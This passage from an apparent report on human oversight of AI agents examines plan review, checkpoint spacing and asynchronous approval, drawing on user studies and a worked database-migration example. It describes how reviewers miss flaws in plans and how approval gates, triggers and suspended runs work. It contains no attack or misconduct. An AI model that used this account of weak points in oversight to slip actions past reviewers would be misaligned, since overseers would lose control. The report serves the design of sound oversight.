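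In one system, the agent plans up to five actions at once and writes a short prediction of the result of each. After an action, a checker compares the prediction with what happened, measuring similarity in meaning for text and using a vision model for images. If the two agree, the agent continues; otherwise, the system discards the remaining actions and the agent plans again.

Zhu and colleagues tested the method in three simulated environments: household tasks in text (ALFWorld), science experiments in text (ScienceWorld) and household tasks with images (EB-Habitat). The table gives average scores out of 100, followed in brackets by weighted token use relative to planning one action at a time. Tokens are the units of text a model processes.

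| Method | ALFWorld | ScienceWorld | EB-Habitat |
|---|---|---|---|
| One action at a time | 88.8 (1.00) | 89.4 (1.00) | 66.9 (1.00) |
| Several actions, no checks | 83.6 (0.57) | 82.6 (0.41) | 56.6 (0.38) |
| Several actions, results checked | 88.6 (0.65) | 88.9 (0.69) | 67.8 (0.71) |

Checking recovered nearly all of the lost performance and still saved 29 to 35 percent of the tokens. It also outperformed a method that replanned only when the environment reported an error, by 3.7 points in a test on ALFWorld and 5.2 in one on ScienceWorld. This matters for approval because many bad steps produce no error message.

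Nobody approved anything in these experiments, and the agent handled every mismatch itself. A harness could send mismatches to a person instead, but that alone wouldn't save the tax code, because dropping the column would succeed exactly as predicted and the billing job would fail at the end of the month. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that the check comes after the action, so it can't undo an irreversible one. They also exempt actions that only gather information, since nobody can sensibly predict what a search will find. The agent discovers the billing job through such an action. Their system does discard any changes queued behind a search, so the agent would reconsider the deletion knowing about the billing job, but it would still decide without consulting a person.

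For the person to be consulted again, the plan would have to require the agent to test the assumption. Before dropping any column, the agent would search every scheduled job for it and, if it found a match, ask the person.

### How much should the plan spell out?

Tests like that make a plan longer, and length is already a problem. A short plan leaves out the details that cause damage, as "remove duplicate customers" left out the faulty merge rule. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) points out that a single checkbox or command argument can have disproportionate consequences.

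A complete plan for the migration would list 600 steps. Participants in Yan's experiment took 8 seconds per step, and they were judging plain descriptions of everyday errands. Even at that pace, reading the migration plan would take 80 minutes. A shorter plan can also be slow to review if it is bad. One user in the Reddit data spent a long time on a plan that repeatedly included unnecessary parts, such as a new email service when one already existed.

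The company could ask for exact targets and arguments for the forty risky steps and a summary of the rest. At half a minute per step, that is 20 minutes of reading, the same as per-action approval, but with one wait instead of forty. However, some of those details aren't available in advance. As Chen and colleagues note, relevant information may be hidden or already out of date when an agent acts, and some of it appears only after a tool has run.

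When the exact values are unknown, the plan can give a rule and a limit. For the merge, it might read, "combine two records only if the email address matches, and stop if this removes more than 1 percent of customers". A reviewer can read that in seconds and could notice that the rule would wrongly merge couples who share an address, though they may not. The harness can count the affected records on a test copy before the agent changes the live ones. If enough couples share an address, the count will exceed the limit and the agent will have to ask, even if the reviewer missed the mistake.

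## Do people catch mistakes when they review a plan?

A plan that spells out the merge rule gives its reviewer a chance to think of couples who share an email address. The most encouraging evidence that people use such chances is Anthropic's finding that Claude Code users reject 39 percent of plans but only 3 percent of individual permission requests. Anthropic infers from the gap that users scrutinise plans more. They probably do, but the higher rejection rate is weak evidence that they find the mistakes.

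Part of the gap arises because users also send plans back when they change their minds or want something extra. Anthropic doesn't define a rejection. If it counts every draft that a user sent back, 39 percent means about 0.64 rejected drafts for each approved one. Ordinary revisions could produce that figure without any dangerous plans, for example if roughly two in three users asked for one revision and then approved the result.

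Plan-level approval also has the advantage of requiring less frequent review than permission requests, so people have less reason to tire of it. But Anthropic's 1,053 testers missed most dangerous commands even early in a session.

Most importantly, Anthropic doesn't report how many flawed plans its users approved. Suppose 10 of every 100 plans contain a serious mistake, and users send back 39 purely as a matter of taste. They will send back about four of the flawed plans by chance, and the mistakes may well survive into the next draft because nobody pointed them out. Users who caught all ten flawed plans could also send back 39 in total.

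### What people change in a plan

*Magentic-UI* (2025) describes a Microsoft research system that browses the web, writes code and handles files for a user. Its lead agent drafts a plan as a list of steps, which the user can edit, accept or ask to have redone. After an edit, the agent redrafts the plan and shows it again. If the agent later decides it needs a new plan, it asks the user to approve that one too.

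Twelve people tried the system on three errands at once: ordering a pizza, collecting recipes, and working out whether annual aquarium passes would save a family money. The researchers report that seven of them edited plans, usually to add personal preferences. Participants liked being able to edit plans, and one called it their favourite part of the interface from a safety perspective. Five complained that plans were wordy or that single steps combined several ideas. One participant noticed during the work that the agent's aquarium prices weren't coming from the official website, but decided to trust it anyway.

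The developers whom Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed also used planning to get the design they wanted. They questioned the agent's choices, told it which of several approaches to take, and sometimes wrote the central piece of code themselves when the agent kept missing the point. They did this partly to avoid repairs later. This work would produce many rejected drafts, but it is useful because the agent can't know a preference that nobody has stated. However, a reviewer can get the design they want and still overlook a faulty merge rule.

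Magentic-UI's best-known results show a larger benefit, but a language model played the user. On 162 questions from GAIA, a benchmark for general AI assistants, the system answered 30.3 percent correctly by itself and 51.9 percent with help from a simulated user that had a human-written plan for solving each question. With a stronger model as the user and no such plan, the score was 42.6 percent. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) cites Magentic-UI among the systems that do better with a person involved than alone.

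Besides commenting on plans, the simulated user helped when the agent got stuck and supplied the final answer when the agent had none, which happened in 18 percent of tasks for the better-informed version. The experiment therefore can't show how much of the gain came from planning, but it suggests that a reviewer who already knows how to do the job can help a good deal. The agents ran on GPT-4o and the stronger simulated user on o4-mini, models from 2024 and 2025 that are now far behind the best. The plans were also short, with a median of two steps on the benchmark.

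### Six errands, three flawed plans

In *Plan-Then-Execute*, He, Demartini and Gadiraju (2025) tested plan review by recruiting 347 people online to supervise an assistant on six simulated errands. They analyzed 248 of them after excluding the rest, mostly for failing attention checks. About half of the 248 could edit each plan before the assistant carried it out, and the rest had to accept it as written. Independently of that, about half could check and correct each action as it came up, which made four groups of 60 to 64 people. Participants earned a small bonus for every high-quality plan and every correct result.

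The assistant's plans were flawed for exchanging currency, repaying a credit card and booking a television repair, and sound for setting an alarm, booking flights and planning a trip to Japan. People in a pilot study had rated the first three errands as riskier, so the experiment can't separate the effect of risk from the effect of a bad plan.

The researchers graded each plan from 1 to 5 and recorded whether the errand ended correctly. Ranges in the table cover two groups, only one of which could also correct individual actions.

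| Errand | Plan quality, as written | Plan quality, open to editing | Correct results, as written | Correct results, open to editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Currency exchange | 2.0 | 2.3–2.4 | 0% | 10–13% |
| Card repayment | 3.0 | 2.9 | 72–78% | 66–75% |
| Television repair | 3.0 | 2.7–2.9 | 42–44% | 36–52% |
| Alarm | 5.0 | 4.3–4.8 | 89–95% | 75–82% |
| Flights | 5.0 | 4.6–4.8 | 91–98% | 90–92% |
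| Trip to Japan | 5.0 | 4.6–4.7 | 6–23% | 3–22% |

Letting people edit improved only the currency plan. It made the repair plan and all three plans that were already sound worse, and significantly fewer alarms were set correctly. Across all six errands, people who could edit the plan but not correct the actions did worst, with 47 percent correct. People who could do both did best, with 56 percent, and people who could do neither got 54 percent. The differences between the groups were not statistically significant.

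The currency errand is the closest thing here to a planted mistake. The user wanted to buy 10,000 euros and sell 5,000 dollars. The plan put both transactions in one step, but the assistant performs only one action per step, so it left one out. The tutorial had explained the format, and the interface had a button for splitting a step. Even so, only 10 to 13 percent of the people who could edit the plan ended up with the right transactions.

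That test was hard in one respect, because the plan reads well in English and the reviewer had to remember how the software would interpret it. But the line "remove duplicate customers" has much the same problem.

He and colleagues also asked participants whether they trusted each plan to produce a correct outcome. Among those who had to accept the currency plan as written, 80 to 89 percent trusted it, although it failed every time. Across the three flawed plans, 3 to 21 percent of these participants expressed distrust, depending on the errand and the group. The lowest of those figures somewhat overstate how gullible people were, because a flawed plan can still work. The card repayment plan was flawed by the researchers' standard, but it led to the right result more than 70 percent of the time.

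Being able to edit didn't help people tell good plans from bad ones. People who could edit reported more mental effort, time pressure and frustration, and they were less confident in the plans. There was no sign that their confidence dropped more for the flawed plans, which would have been useful. One participant found the planning hard and mostly left the plans alone because they "looked fine".

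Some participants probably damaged sound plans by cutting details that looked redundant but that the assistant needed. They used the "delete step" button 394 times, against 183 uses of "add step" and 126 of "split step", and the grading penalised missing details. The averages may slightly understate the damage, since the researchers excluded four people who had each produced more than three low-quality plans.

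The assistant ran on GPT-3.5-turbo, which is now very old. Current agents write much better plans and would be unlikely to mishandle two transactions in one step, so reviewers would have fewer flaws to find, and the remaining ones would probably be harder to see. Careless edits would also more often spoil a correct plan. People's tendency to believe a tidy plan probably depends less on the model. But the participants were members of the public doing invented errands, and a database engineer reviewing a plan for their own company's records has more knowledge and more at stake.

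### Prevention without correction

Even a careful reader of a plan can't catch mistakes the assistant makes later, while carrying it out. The plan for the trip to Japan earned full marks, but the assistant usually then picked an itinerary that didn't match the request. People who could not correct individual actions got the right trip 3 to 6 percent of the time, compared with 22 to 23 percent for those who could. Across the experiment, 235 of the 717 errands with a top-graded plan still went wrong, mostly because the assistant filled in a wrong value or failed to produce a valid action. A modern agent would make far fewer of these errors.

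In *Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), 48 people supervised agents on the live web under four strategies, which differed in how people delegated the work and how closely they stayed involved. Agents took problematic actions less often under the plan-based strategies, but those strategies did not equally improve people's success at intervening once such an action was visible.

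Plan-based oversight seemed to prevent problems in that study, which matters a great deal when an action is irreversible. It is less clear that people prevented them by finding flaws in the plans. An agent may behave better because it had to write a plan first, or because the plan limited what it did. Testing this would require a comparison group in which the agent writes a plan and nobody reviews it. An experiment by He and colleagues included such a group and found that human editing added little.

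Chen and colleagues also found that whether people intervened depended partly on whether a risky moment seemed to call for judgement. An approved plan could make such moments harder to recognise. If the migration plan lists the old tax code column for removal, dropping it looks like an expected step, and someone watching has little reason to stop it.

### What the reviewer expects

Airline pilots prefer management by consent because it keeps them in control, but it protects them only if they notice what they are agreeing to. In *Management by consent in human-machine systems*, Olson and Sarter (2001) asked 30 Boeing 757 pilots to fly eight descent scenarios while responding to instructions from air traffic control. Every scenario contained a conflict, either because the instruction had incompatible goals or because the cockpit automation proposed an inappropriate way to carry it out. Both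 kinds happen in practice, according to survey data used in Olson and Sarter (1999).

The pilots often missed the conflicts, especially under time pressure, and so let the automation go ahead. They were particularly bad at catching faults in how the automation carried out the instruction, and were most likely to miss these when the automation did more than they expected.

A migration plan that deletes the old database before testing the new one has incompatible goals, and an engineer might well spot that from the order of the steps. The faulty merge is a problem of implementation. The agent removes duplicates, as the reviewer expects, but it also combines the records of different people. If reviewers of software plans resemble pilots, they will miss this kind of mistake most often.

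The comparison is imperfect, since a pilot in a descent has much less time than someone with fifteen minutes to read a document. But the pilots were professionals working in their own field, so expertise alone doesn't solve the problem. Olson and Sarter attribute the difficulty to poor feedback from the automation and the pilots' trouble predicting what it would do. If they are right, a preview of the merge's effects, such as twenty of the record pairs the agent intends to combine, may help more than a longer description. A reviewer could then notice two different first names in one pair without having to predict what the merge would do.

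Reviewers normally see the agent's plan before forming their own view, which may also make them more likely to approve it. Mitchell and colleagues cite research on anchoring, which finds that people agree more readily with an AI system's decision if they see it before making their own. Before reviewers open the plan, a company could ask them to write down what must not happen to the customer records, although none of these studies tested whether that helps.

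A mistake missed in a plan can do more harm if people don't check the code closely afterwards. Dhanorkar and colleagues found that several developers treated the plan as an accurate account of what the agent had done, and checked it in place of much of the code review. One of them said, "I just look at the plan". For a developer who works this way, approving the plan is the main check on the merge rule, and they may never read the finished code closely.

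Some developers also deferred to the agent on subjects they didn't know. One had shipped a feature in a programming language they had started learning a month earlier, after reading every line and thinking it looked right. Such shortcuts do less harm when the work is small, as it was for most of these developers. In a 600-step migration, the agent has many more chances to depart from the plan, and the reviewer is more likely to meet something outside their expertise.

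### Planting flaws on purpose

None of these studies measured how often a competent reviewer finds a serious flaw in a long, realistic plan. Researchers could measure this by planting flaws in such plans. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) did something similar with finished work. It had 36 people use a coding agent whose output was sometimes correct, sometimes silently flawed and sometimes visibly broken, and compared their behaviour by programming experience. Its preliminary study of 12 people found that users can describe paying less attention but may not notice it as it happens, so asking reviewers how carefully they read is a poor substitute for a test.

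For plans, the researchers might describe the same migration in 10, 40 and 160 lines and give each version to database engineers and to general programmers. Some copies would contain one flaw, such as a step in the wrong order, a missing check for jobs that still use a column, or the merge rule, which looks wrong only to someone who considers who the customers are. Most copies should have no flaw, because real flaws are uncommon and people look harder when they expect to find one.

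A rejection should count as a catch only if the reviewer identifies the flaw. The experiment should also measure how often reviewers reject sound plans, because someone who rejects 39 percent of both the flawed and the sound plans isn't detecting flaws. The people who approved individual actions in Yan's experiment were detecting problems, because they refused far more of the overreaching actions than of the necessary ones. Another group should see the same merge as a permission prompt among forty others, since a company choosing between the two designs needs to know which one helps people catch the mistake more often.

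The study would have to be fairly large. If each reviewer sees one flawed plan, telling a 40 percent detection rate from a 20 percent one takes about 80 people per group by the usual statistical standards. Testing three plan lengths and two levels of expertise would require six groups, or nearly 500 people. Anthropic hired about twice that many testers, but experienced database engineers are harder to find.

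The most useful result for anyone writing plans would be how a plan's length affects the reviewer's chance of catching a mistake. Listing exact targets for all forty risky steps gives a reviewer more to check, but it also makes the faulty merge easier to miss. If reviewers caught far fewer mistakes in 40-line plans than in 10-line ones, the company would do better with one page of rules and limits, even though that page leaves most of the work undescribed.

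## How often should a long-running agent stop for review?

If the reviewer of the migration plan misses the faulty merge rule, the next chance to catch it is when somebody reviews the work. With batched checkpoints, the review interval determines how soon that happens, and the company wants an interval that keeps the total time spent on waiting, reading and rework low.

Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2026), in *When Should Users Check?*, treated this choice as a calculation. They first watched eight people use existing agents for five tasks, such as planning a trip and copying invoices into a spreadsheet. Seven of the eight disliked checking only at the end, and one would rather have done the job themselves than check every step.

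Most participants dealt with mistakes in the same way. They checked whether the result was what they wanted (confirmation). If it wasn't, they went through the record from the beginning until they found the first bad step (diagnosis). They then told the agent how to fix that step (correction), and the agent repeated everything from there on (redo). In the migration, a reviewer might notice that the customer count is too low, trace the drop to the merge, explain that couples can share an email address, and wait while the agent repeats the merge and everything built on it.

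### The expected time, term by term

Zhou and colleagues give each step its own probability of success. Once a step goes wrong, every later step counts as wrong too until a person finds the error. Suppose a person has confirmed the work up to step i, and the agent will next stop after step j. The expected time from there to the end of the task is:

T(i, j) = confirm(j) + P(no error) × V(j) + Σ P(first error at m) × [diagnose(i+1 to m) + correct(m) + redo(m to j) + V(m−1)]

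The sum runs over every step m from i+1 to j, and V(x) is the shortest expected time left once a person has confirmed the work up to step x.

The first term is the time the person takes to judge the work at the checkpoint, regardless of what they find. The second term covers the case where the stretch has no errors. The probability of this case is the product of its steps' success probabilities, and the task then continues from step j.

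The sum covers each step m in the stretch where the first error could occur, which requires all the steps before m to succeed and step m to fail. If each of three steps has a 90 percent chance of success, the chance that the third is the first to fail is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.1, or 8.1 percent. The person then inspects the steps one at a time up to m, explains the mistake, and waits while the agent repeats the work from m to j. Only the work before m counts as confirmed, so the calculation continues from step m−1.

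The formula leaves out the agent's first run through each step, which takes the same time under any schedule. The time spent explaining corrections doesn't affect the choice of schedule either, because someone has to correct every error no matter when it's found.

### Working backwards through five steps

The best place for the next stop depends on the best choices later in the task, so the calculation works backwards from the end, where there is always a check. In Zhou and colleagues' example, five steps succeed with probabilities 0.7, 0.7, 0.9, 0.85 and 0.85. Confirming a result, inspecting a step and redoing a step each take one unit of time.

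If only step 5 is left, the check takes 1 unit of time. There is a 15 percent chance that the step is wrong, in which case inspecting it takes 1 unit, redoing it takes another, and the process repeats from the check. The expected time V is therefore 1 + 0.15 × (2 + V), which gives V = 1.53 units. With steps 4 and 5 left, stopping after step 4 takes an expected 2.96 units, while running both steps before stopping takes 2.39, so it is better to skip the first check. Repeating this calculation for the earlier steps gives the following expected times, which exclude the time for explaining corrections.

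| First unchecked step | Stop after 1 | Stop after 2 | Stop after 3 | Stop after 4 | Stop after 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.69 | **7.51** | 7.85 | 8.42 | 8.89 |
| 2 | | 5.50 | **5.48** | 5.77 | 5.94 |
| 3 | | | 3.67 | 3.52 | **3.22** |
| 4 | | | | 2.96 | **2.39** |
| 5 | | | | | **1.53** |

The lowest figure in each row marks the best next stop. The agent does steps 1 and 2, then stops. If both are right, step 3 is the first unchecked step and the next stop comes after step 5. This schedule has an expected cost of 7.5 units, compared with 9.0 for checking every step and 9.7 for checking only at the end. The second row applies only if the reviewer finds step 1 right and step 2 wrong. The next stop then comes after step 3. These choices match those of Zhou and colleagues (1 to 2, 2 to 3, and 3 to 5) if you read each starting number as the first unchecked step.

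The first stop comes early because the first two steps are the least reliable. When Zhou and colleagues simulated a 16-step task with four error-prone steps in the middle, the best schedule likewise put more of its checks among those four.

### Forty-eight people and one mistake per run

Zhou and colleagues compared calculated checkpoint schedules with review only at the end. Their 48 participants supervised a simulated agent as it filled a shopping cart (8 steps), edited an image (12 steps) and played a cooking game (16 steps). Each person did every task both ways, with different content but the agent's mistake in the same place. Intermediate checkpoints cut the average time by 13.54 percent, from 265 to 229 seconds, and 39 of the 48 participants (81 percent) preferred them.

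The time checkpoints saved depended on when the agent made its mistake. They cut the time by about 29 percent if the agent went wrong early and by 2 percent if it went wrong in the middle. If the mistake came late, they added 4.5 percent, since the earlier checks had found nothing and there was little left to redo.

The 13.54 percent saving probably overstates the average for agents with these error rates. Every run in the comparison contained a mistake, but by the researchers' reliability estimates, about a third of such runs would contain none. In those runs, a checkpoint only causes delay. But real runs can also contain several mistakes, which would make checkpoints more useful. The agent was a sequence of stored screenshots with fixed errors, so the experiment couldn't show how a real agent responds to a correction.

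The experiment shows that a few checks can beat a single one at the end, but not that the calculated spacing is the best, because nobody in it checked every step. To compare that spacing with a wider range of schedules, Zhou and colleagues ran a simulation that placed checks at random, from about one per task to one at nearly every step, running each version 5,000 times. Time was highest at the two extremes, and the calculated schedule did slightly better than the best random one. However, the simulation used the same assumptions as the formula, so it tests the arithmetic and not how people behave.

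One of those assumptions is that a reviewer always finds the mistake. In the earlier study with eight people, participants missed an error in 5 of 40 trials. Whether reviewers actually read long batches is a separate question.

### A simpler rule for rare errors

The agents in the experiment got between 7 and 12.5 percent of steps wrong. Even at 7 percent, an agent would make about 42 mistakes in the 600-step migration, far more than you should expect from a current agent. When errors are much rarer, a simpler rule is good enough for choosing a review interval. The rule is an approximation derived for this report, not a result from Zhou and colleagues.

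Let q be the chance that a step goes wrong and k the review interval. A review takes a seconds to get started, however long the batch is, plus b seconds of reading per step, or a + bk in total. The chance of an error in the batch is about qk. On average the error is halfway through, so the person inspects about k/2 steps to find it and the agent redoes about k/2 steps after it. If inspecting and redoing one step take d seconds together, the expected rework is qk × dk/2. Adding the two costs and dividing by k gives the cost per step:

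cost per step = b + a/k + qdk/2

A longer interval spreads the fixed cost over more steps but increases the rework. The total is lowest when a/k equals qdk/2, which happens at:

k = √(2a / (qd))

Suppose the reviewer takes 120 seconds to get back into the task and 6 seconds to read each step, and inspecting and redoing a step takes 60 seconds.

| Error rate per step | Best interval | Cost per step | Checkpoints in 600 steps | Total for 600 steps |
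|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 20 steps | 18 seconds | 30 | 3 hours |
| 0.25% | 40 steps | 12 seconds | 15 | 2 hours |
| 0.01% | 200 steps | 7.2 seconds | 3 | 1 hour 12 minutes |

The company doesn't need to know the error rate precisely. At 1 percent, it loses 21 seconds per step instead of 18 if it stops the agent twice as often or half as often as it would under the rule.

The fixed time per checkpoint, a, includes any time the agent spends waiting for somebody to notice that it has stopped. If that takes six minutes, as in the earlier comparison of waiting times, a rises from 120 to 480 seconds and the best interval doubles. Even then, the four checkpoints in that comparison, set 150 steps apart, would be best only for an agent that makes about one mistake in 1,400 steps.

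Computer engineers have used a rule of this form for half a century. In *A First Order Approximation to the Optimum Checkpoint Interval* (1974), Young worked out how often a computer should save its state so that a long job doesn't have to start over after a crash. The best time between saves is √(2 × time to save × average time between failures). Young calculated 21 minutes for an IBM computer that took 15 seconds to save and ran for an average of 14.72 hours between failures. Young wrote that people had previously relied on rules of thumb with little to justify them. According to *Optimal Checkpoint Interval with Availability as an Objective Function* (2024), researchers and practitioners still use the formula.

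A crash destroys good work done since the last save, while an agent's unnoticed mistake spoils the work that comes after it. The two rules look alike because each event affects half an interval on average. But Young assumed that people notice a failure almost immediately, whereas somebody has to find an agent's mistake. Young also treated the time to save as fixed, while longer batches take longer to review because there is more to read. Young's formula has no equivalent of b, which becomes the main source of overhead as agents improve.

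### Better agents still produce work to read

A more reliable agent can go longer between stops, but cutting the error rate to a quarter only doubles the best interval. At that interval, the time spent per step is b + √(2aqd), which never falls below the reading time b, even if the agent makes no mistakes. In the example, an agent that makes a hundred times fewer mistakes reduces the time per step from 18 seconds to 7.2.

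The total therefore grows with the length of the task. Reading 600 steps at 6 seconds each takes an hour, and reading 6,000 takes ten hours. Review also takes a larger share of the time as agents speed up. The agent in the migration spends 24 seconds on each step. At an error rate of 0.25 percent, review and rework add another 12 seconds per step, a third of the total. If the agent worked four times as fast, review and rework would make up roughly two-thirds.

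By mid-August 2026, OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labour, according to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026). Before June, the agents' total running time had been less than the people's working time. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* converts the August figure to 24.8 agent-hours per eight-hour workday, summed across agents running at the same time, and points out that this doesn't mean researchers got 3.1 times as much done.

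At the migration's pace of 150 steps an hour, those agents would take about 3,700 steps per human workday. Reading them all at 6 seconds each would take more than six hours of an eight-hour day. According to OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* (2026), the top 1 percent of users inside the company regularly ran more than 60 agent-hours a day by June. At the same pace, those agents would take more than 9,000 steps a day, which would require more than 15 hours of reading.

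The pace is only an assumption, and the agents spend some of their time monitoring experiments, which may produce little to read. But a researcher reviewing 3,700 steps in an hour would have about one second for each. OpenAI doesn't say how much of this work anyone reviews.

OpenAI found that people had still intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks from the six months before the September post that would take a person four to eight hours. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reported that the company said in November that its agents were completing 46 percent of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help. If each of those tasks took 600 steps, and any mistake meant that the agent needed help, the agents would be making about one mistake every 770 steps, and the best interval between reviews would be about 56 steps.

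*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) found that reviewers did not keep up at a mid-sized software company that aimed to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer with the help of AI. The number of pull requests grew to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, but the number of reviewers grew to only 1.5 times, so each reviewer's load doubled. The share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89 to 68 percent. The share of changes that developers later reversed didn't rise, so there was no sudden collapse in quality, but that measure misses many defects.

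Public code repositories show a similar pattern among the heaviest users. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers 224 organisations that develop AI or run notable AI projects. People reviewed about 80 percent of pull requests that showed no sign of AI use, both before and after coding agents arrived. For contributors the study classes as "fleet operators", the review rate fell from about 50 percent in early 2024 to below 30 percent.

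*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends capping each person's review load and, when requests exceed the cap, adding reviewers, slowing the system down or pausing less important agents. Slowing or pausing agents means their progress again depends on how quickly people can review their work.

The alternative is to lower b by giving people less to read. In the migration, someone could compare the customer counts before and after the merge instead of reading the steps in between. That would take under a minute and might well reveal the faulty rule, but it would miss a mistake that leaves the count unchanged, such as giving customers the wrong access to live records. A short summary of a long run can also hide the point at which the decisive action happened, as *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) warns.

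### A stop before the action

Both the formula and the simpler rule measure a mistake by the time it takes to redo the work. That measure doesn't work for an irreversible action such as deleting the old database, where even a review after every step would come too late.

The person has to decide before the deletion, whatever the review interval. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) makes the same point about irreversible software releases, where a checkpoint afterwards can only record what happened. Zhou and colleagues suggest adding mandatory checkpoints for high-stakes actions to their method, however accurate the agent seems.

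These extra stops may add little time, because irreversible actions seem to be rare. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) put them at 0.8 percent of nearly a million actions sampled from agents that use its models. At that rate, the migration would contain about five irreversible actions. Approving each one would take about half an hour in total, at the 6.5 minutes per request assumed earlier. The 0.8 percent figure is rough, since Anthropic's own model classified the actions one at a time, with limited information about the systems around them.

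Some reversible actions make earlier mistakes harder to fix. After the website switch, for example, customers start changing the merged records, so fixing an earlier mistake also means working out which change belongs to which customer. The redo time in the formula jumps at that step, so a check just before the switch is worthwhile even if the last one was only ten steps earlier.

### Intervals, milestones and triggers

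Stopping at fixed intervals is simple and doesn't depend on the agent's judgement, but the agent may have to stop halfway through copying a table, for example, when there is no finished result to check. Stopping at milestones avoids this problem.

Milestones rarely fall exactly where the rule would put them, but stopping somewhat early or late adds little overhead. With an error rate of 0.25 percent and a best interval of 40 steps, stopping after 30 or 55 steps instead adds about 0.3 seconds to an overhead of 12 seconds per step. Young likewise treated the calculated interval as a goal that a job could meet only roughly if it saved its state at the end of steps of different lengths. Very long gaps between milestones are a bigger problem. If the agent takes 200 steps to write and test the conversion scripts, the overhead rises to 21.6 seconds per step by the same formula, so the company should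 add a stop or two in between.

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives a typical rule for risk triggers: the agent should ask a person if its estimated chance of success falls below a threshold, the next action is on a list of irreversible ones, or the cost exceeds a spending limit. *Agent-Native Applications* (2026) adds unusual behaviour across a group of agents as a reason for review. Some of the developers whom Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed used an informal trigger, noticing that an agent had lost track of its task when it took abnormally long.

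The merge would set off none of these triggers, because the agent is confident in its rule, the old database still exists, and the step finishes quickly and cheaply. Triggers work best for risks that someone listed in advance or that leave a visible sign, while a scheduled checkpoint can catch a mistake that looked like ordinary progress.

Agents can also stop on their own initiative. Anthropic found that on complex tasks, Claude Code paused to ask for clarification more often than users interrupted it. It most often stopped to offer the user a choice between approaches (35 percent of stops), and 11 percent of stops were to get approval or confirmation. An agent might ask what counts as a duplicate customer before merging any records, but only if it recognizes that the definition is unclear.

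*Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (2026) recommends fixed checkpoints for steps known in advance to need review, and escalation where the agent's reliability varies unpredictably. Fixed checkpoints also make the process easier to audit, because everyone knows where a review should have taken place.

The methods work well together. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (Sun, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tried a combination on five research tasks with OpenAI's Codex. The agent reviewed its own work at milestones, at warning signs, and at least every 10 tool calls or 5 minutes, and it brought important choices to the user. For the migration, the company might require approval before every irreversible action, review the work at milestones roughly 40 steps apart, and set a maximum gap between reviews so that a long stretch without a milestone still gets checked.

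The company could then adjust the spacing between reviews as it learns how reliable the agent is. Zhou and colleagues propose starting with an estimate from benchmarks and updating it after each success or failure. Suppose the company starts with the equivalent of 99 good steps and 1 bad one. The estimated error rate is then 1 percent, and the interval is 20 steps. After ten reviews without an error, the count is 299 good steps and 1 bad one, so the estimated error rate falls to 0.33 percent and the interval grows to about 35 steps.

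This is risky if the reviewer misses mistakes. Each missed mistake counts as a success, which lowers the estimated error rate and moves the checkpoints further apart, so there is more work to redo when a mistake is finally found. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* suggests planting known errors in the work that people review and measuring how many they catch. If reviewers catch only half of them, the true error rate is probably about twice the observed one, and the interval should be about 30 percent shorter.

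## Can the agent keep working while a decision is pending?

Batched checkpoints reduce how often the agent stops, but it still has to wait at each one. Developers use "asynchronous" sign-off to mean two arrangements, only one of which removes the wait. In *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI*, "async approval" means that the agent pauses, notifies a person by email or Slack, and resumes once they approve. The person can answer at a convenient time, but the task stays paused until they do. Cursor's *Subagents, Skills, and Image Generation*, release notes for a coding tool now called Grok Build, describes the other arrangement. After asking the user a question, the tool's agent can keep reading files, making edits and running commands, and it incorporates the answer as soon as it arrives.

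### Suspending the agent

The large agent platforms mostly document pausing the run until a person decides. OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review* describes how this works for agents built with its toolkit. When the agent proposes an action that needs approval, the toolkit records a request instead of carrying out the action. It then gives the developer's application the request and the saved state of the run. The application shows the request to a person, records the decision, and resumes the same run from that state. If the person takes a long time, the application can keep the state in storage.

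Anthropic's hosted agents work in much the same way. According to Anthropic's *Permission policies*, the session sends out the pending action, goes idle and waits indefinitely. A person who refuses the action can attach an explanation, which the agent receives with the refusal.

Suspending an agent while it waits for a decision frees the computer it was running on. Cloudflare's *Human-in-the-loop patterns* describes approvals that can stay open for months without keeping an agent running, and Pydantic's toolkit for building agents lets developers defer an action when waiting for its result would keep the agent's process running for too long. *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions*, guidance from Amazon Web Services, warns that if an agent's wait blocks the platform's health checks, the platform ends the session after 15 minutes. But suspending the agent doesn't shorten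 the task. If a person takes an hour to approve the customer merge, the migration finishes an hour later whether or not the agent was suspended.

Resuming can also repeat work that should happen only once. In LangGraph, an agent framework from LangChain, a resumed agent reruns the whole block of code that contained the request. If the block created a customer record before asking, resuming creates a second one. LangChain advises developers to put such actions after the pause or make them safe to repeat. Cloudflare's system for agents that write code keeps a log instead. When the agent resumes, the system replays the results of calls that had already finished, then carries out the approved one.

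### Continuing without the answer

Agents usually stop for an answer because, as Yakushev, Mazur and colleagues note in *LLMs are General Asynchronous Agents* (2026), they work through their loop in strict sequence, and an unanswered request leaves no result to read before the next step. To keep the agent going, the harness has to put something in place of the missing result. For the merge, the procedure could look like this:

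1. The agent proposes the merge. The harness saves the exact script and its arguments, sends the request to a person, and tells the agent that the request is pending.
2. The agent works out which remaining steps need the merge and starts on the others, or tries the merge on a copy.
3. The person answers, and the harness passes the answer to the agent between two steps.
4. After an approval, the harness checks that the request still fits the current data and runs the merge. After a rejection, the agent corrects the rule and discards whatever it had built on the old one.

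In a workflow run, Anthropic's hosted agents divide the work among several threads, and one thread can wait for approval while the others carry on. Because the others are still running, the session may never go idle, so an application that watches only for idle sessions won't notice the approval request. The request also lapses if the run ends before anyone answers.

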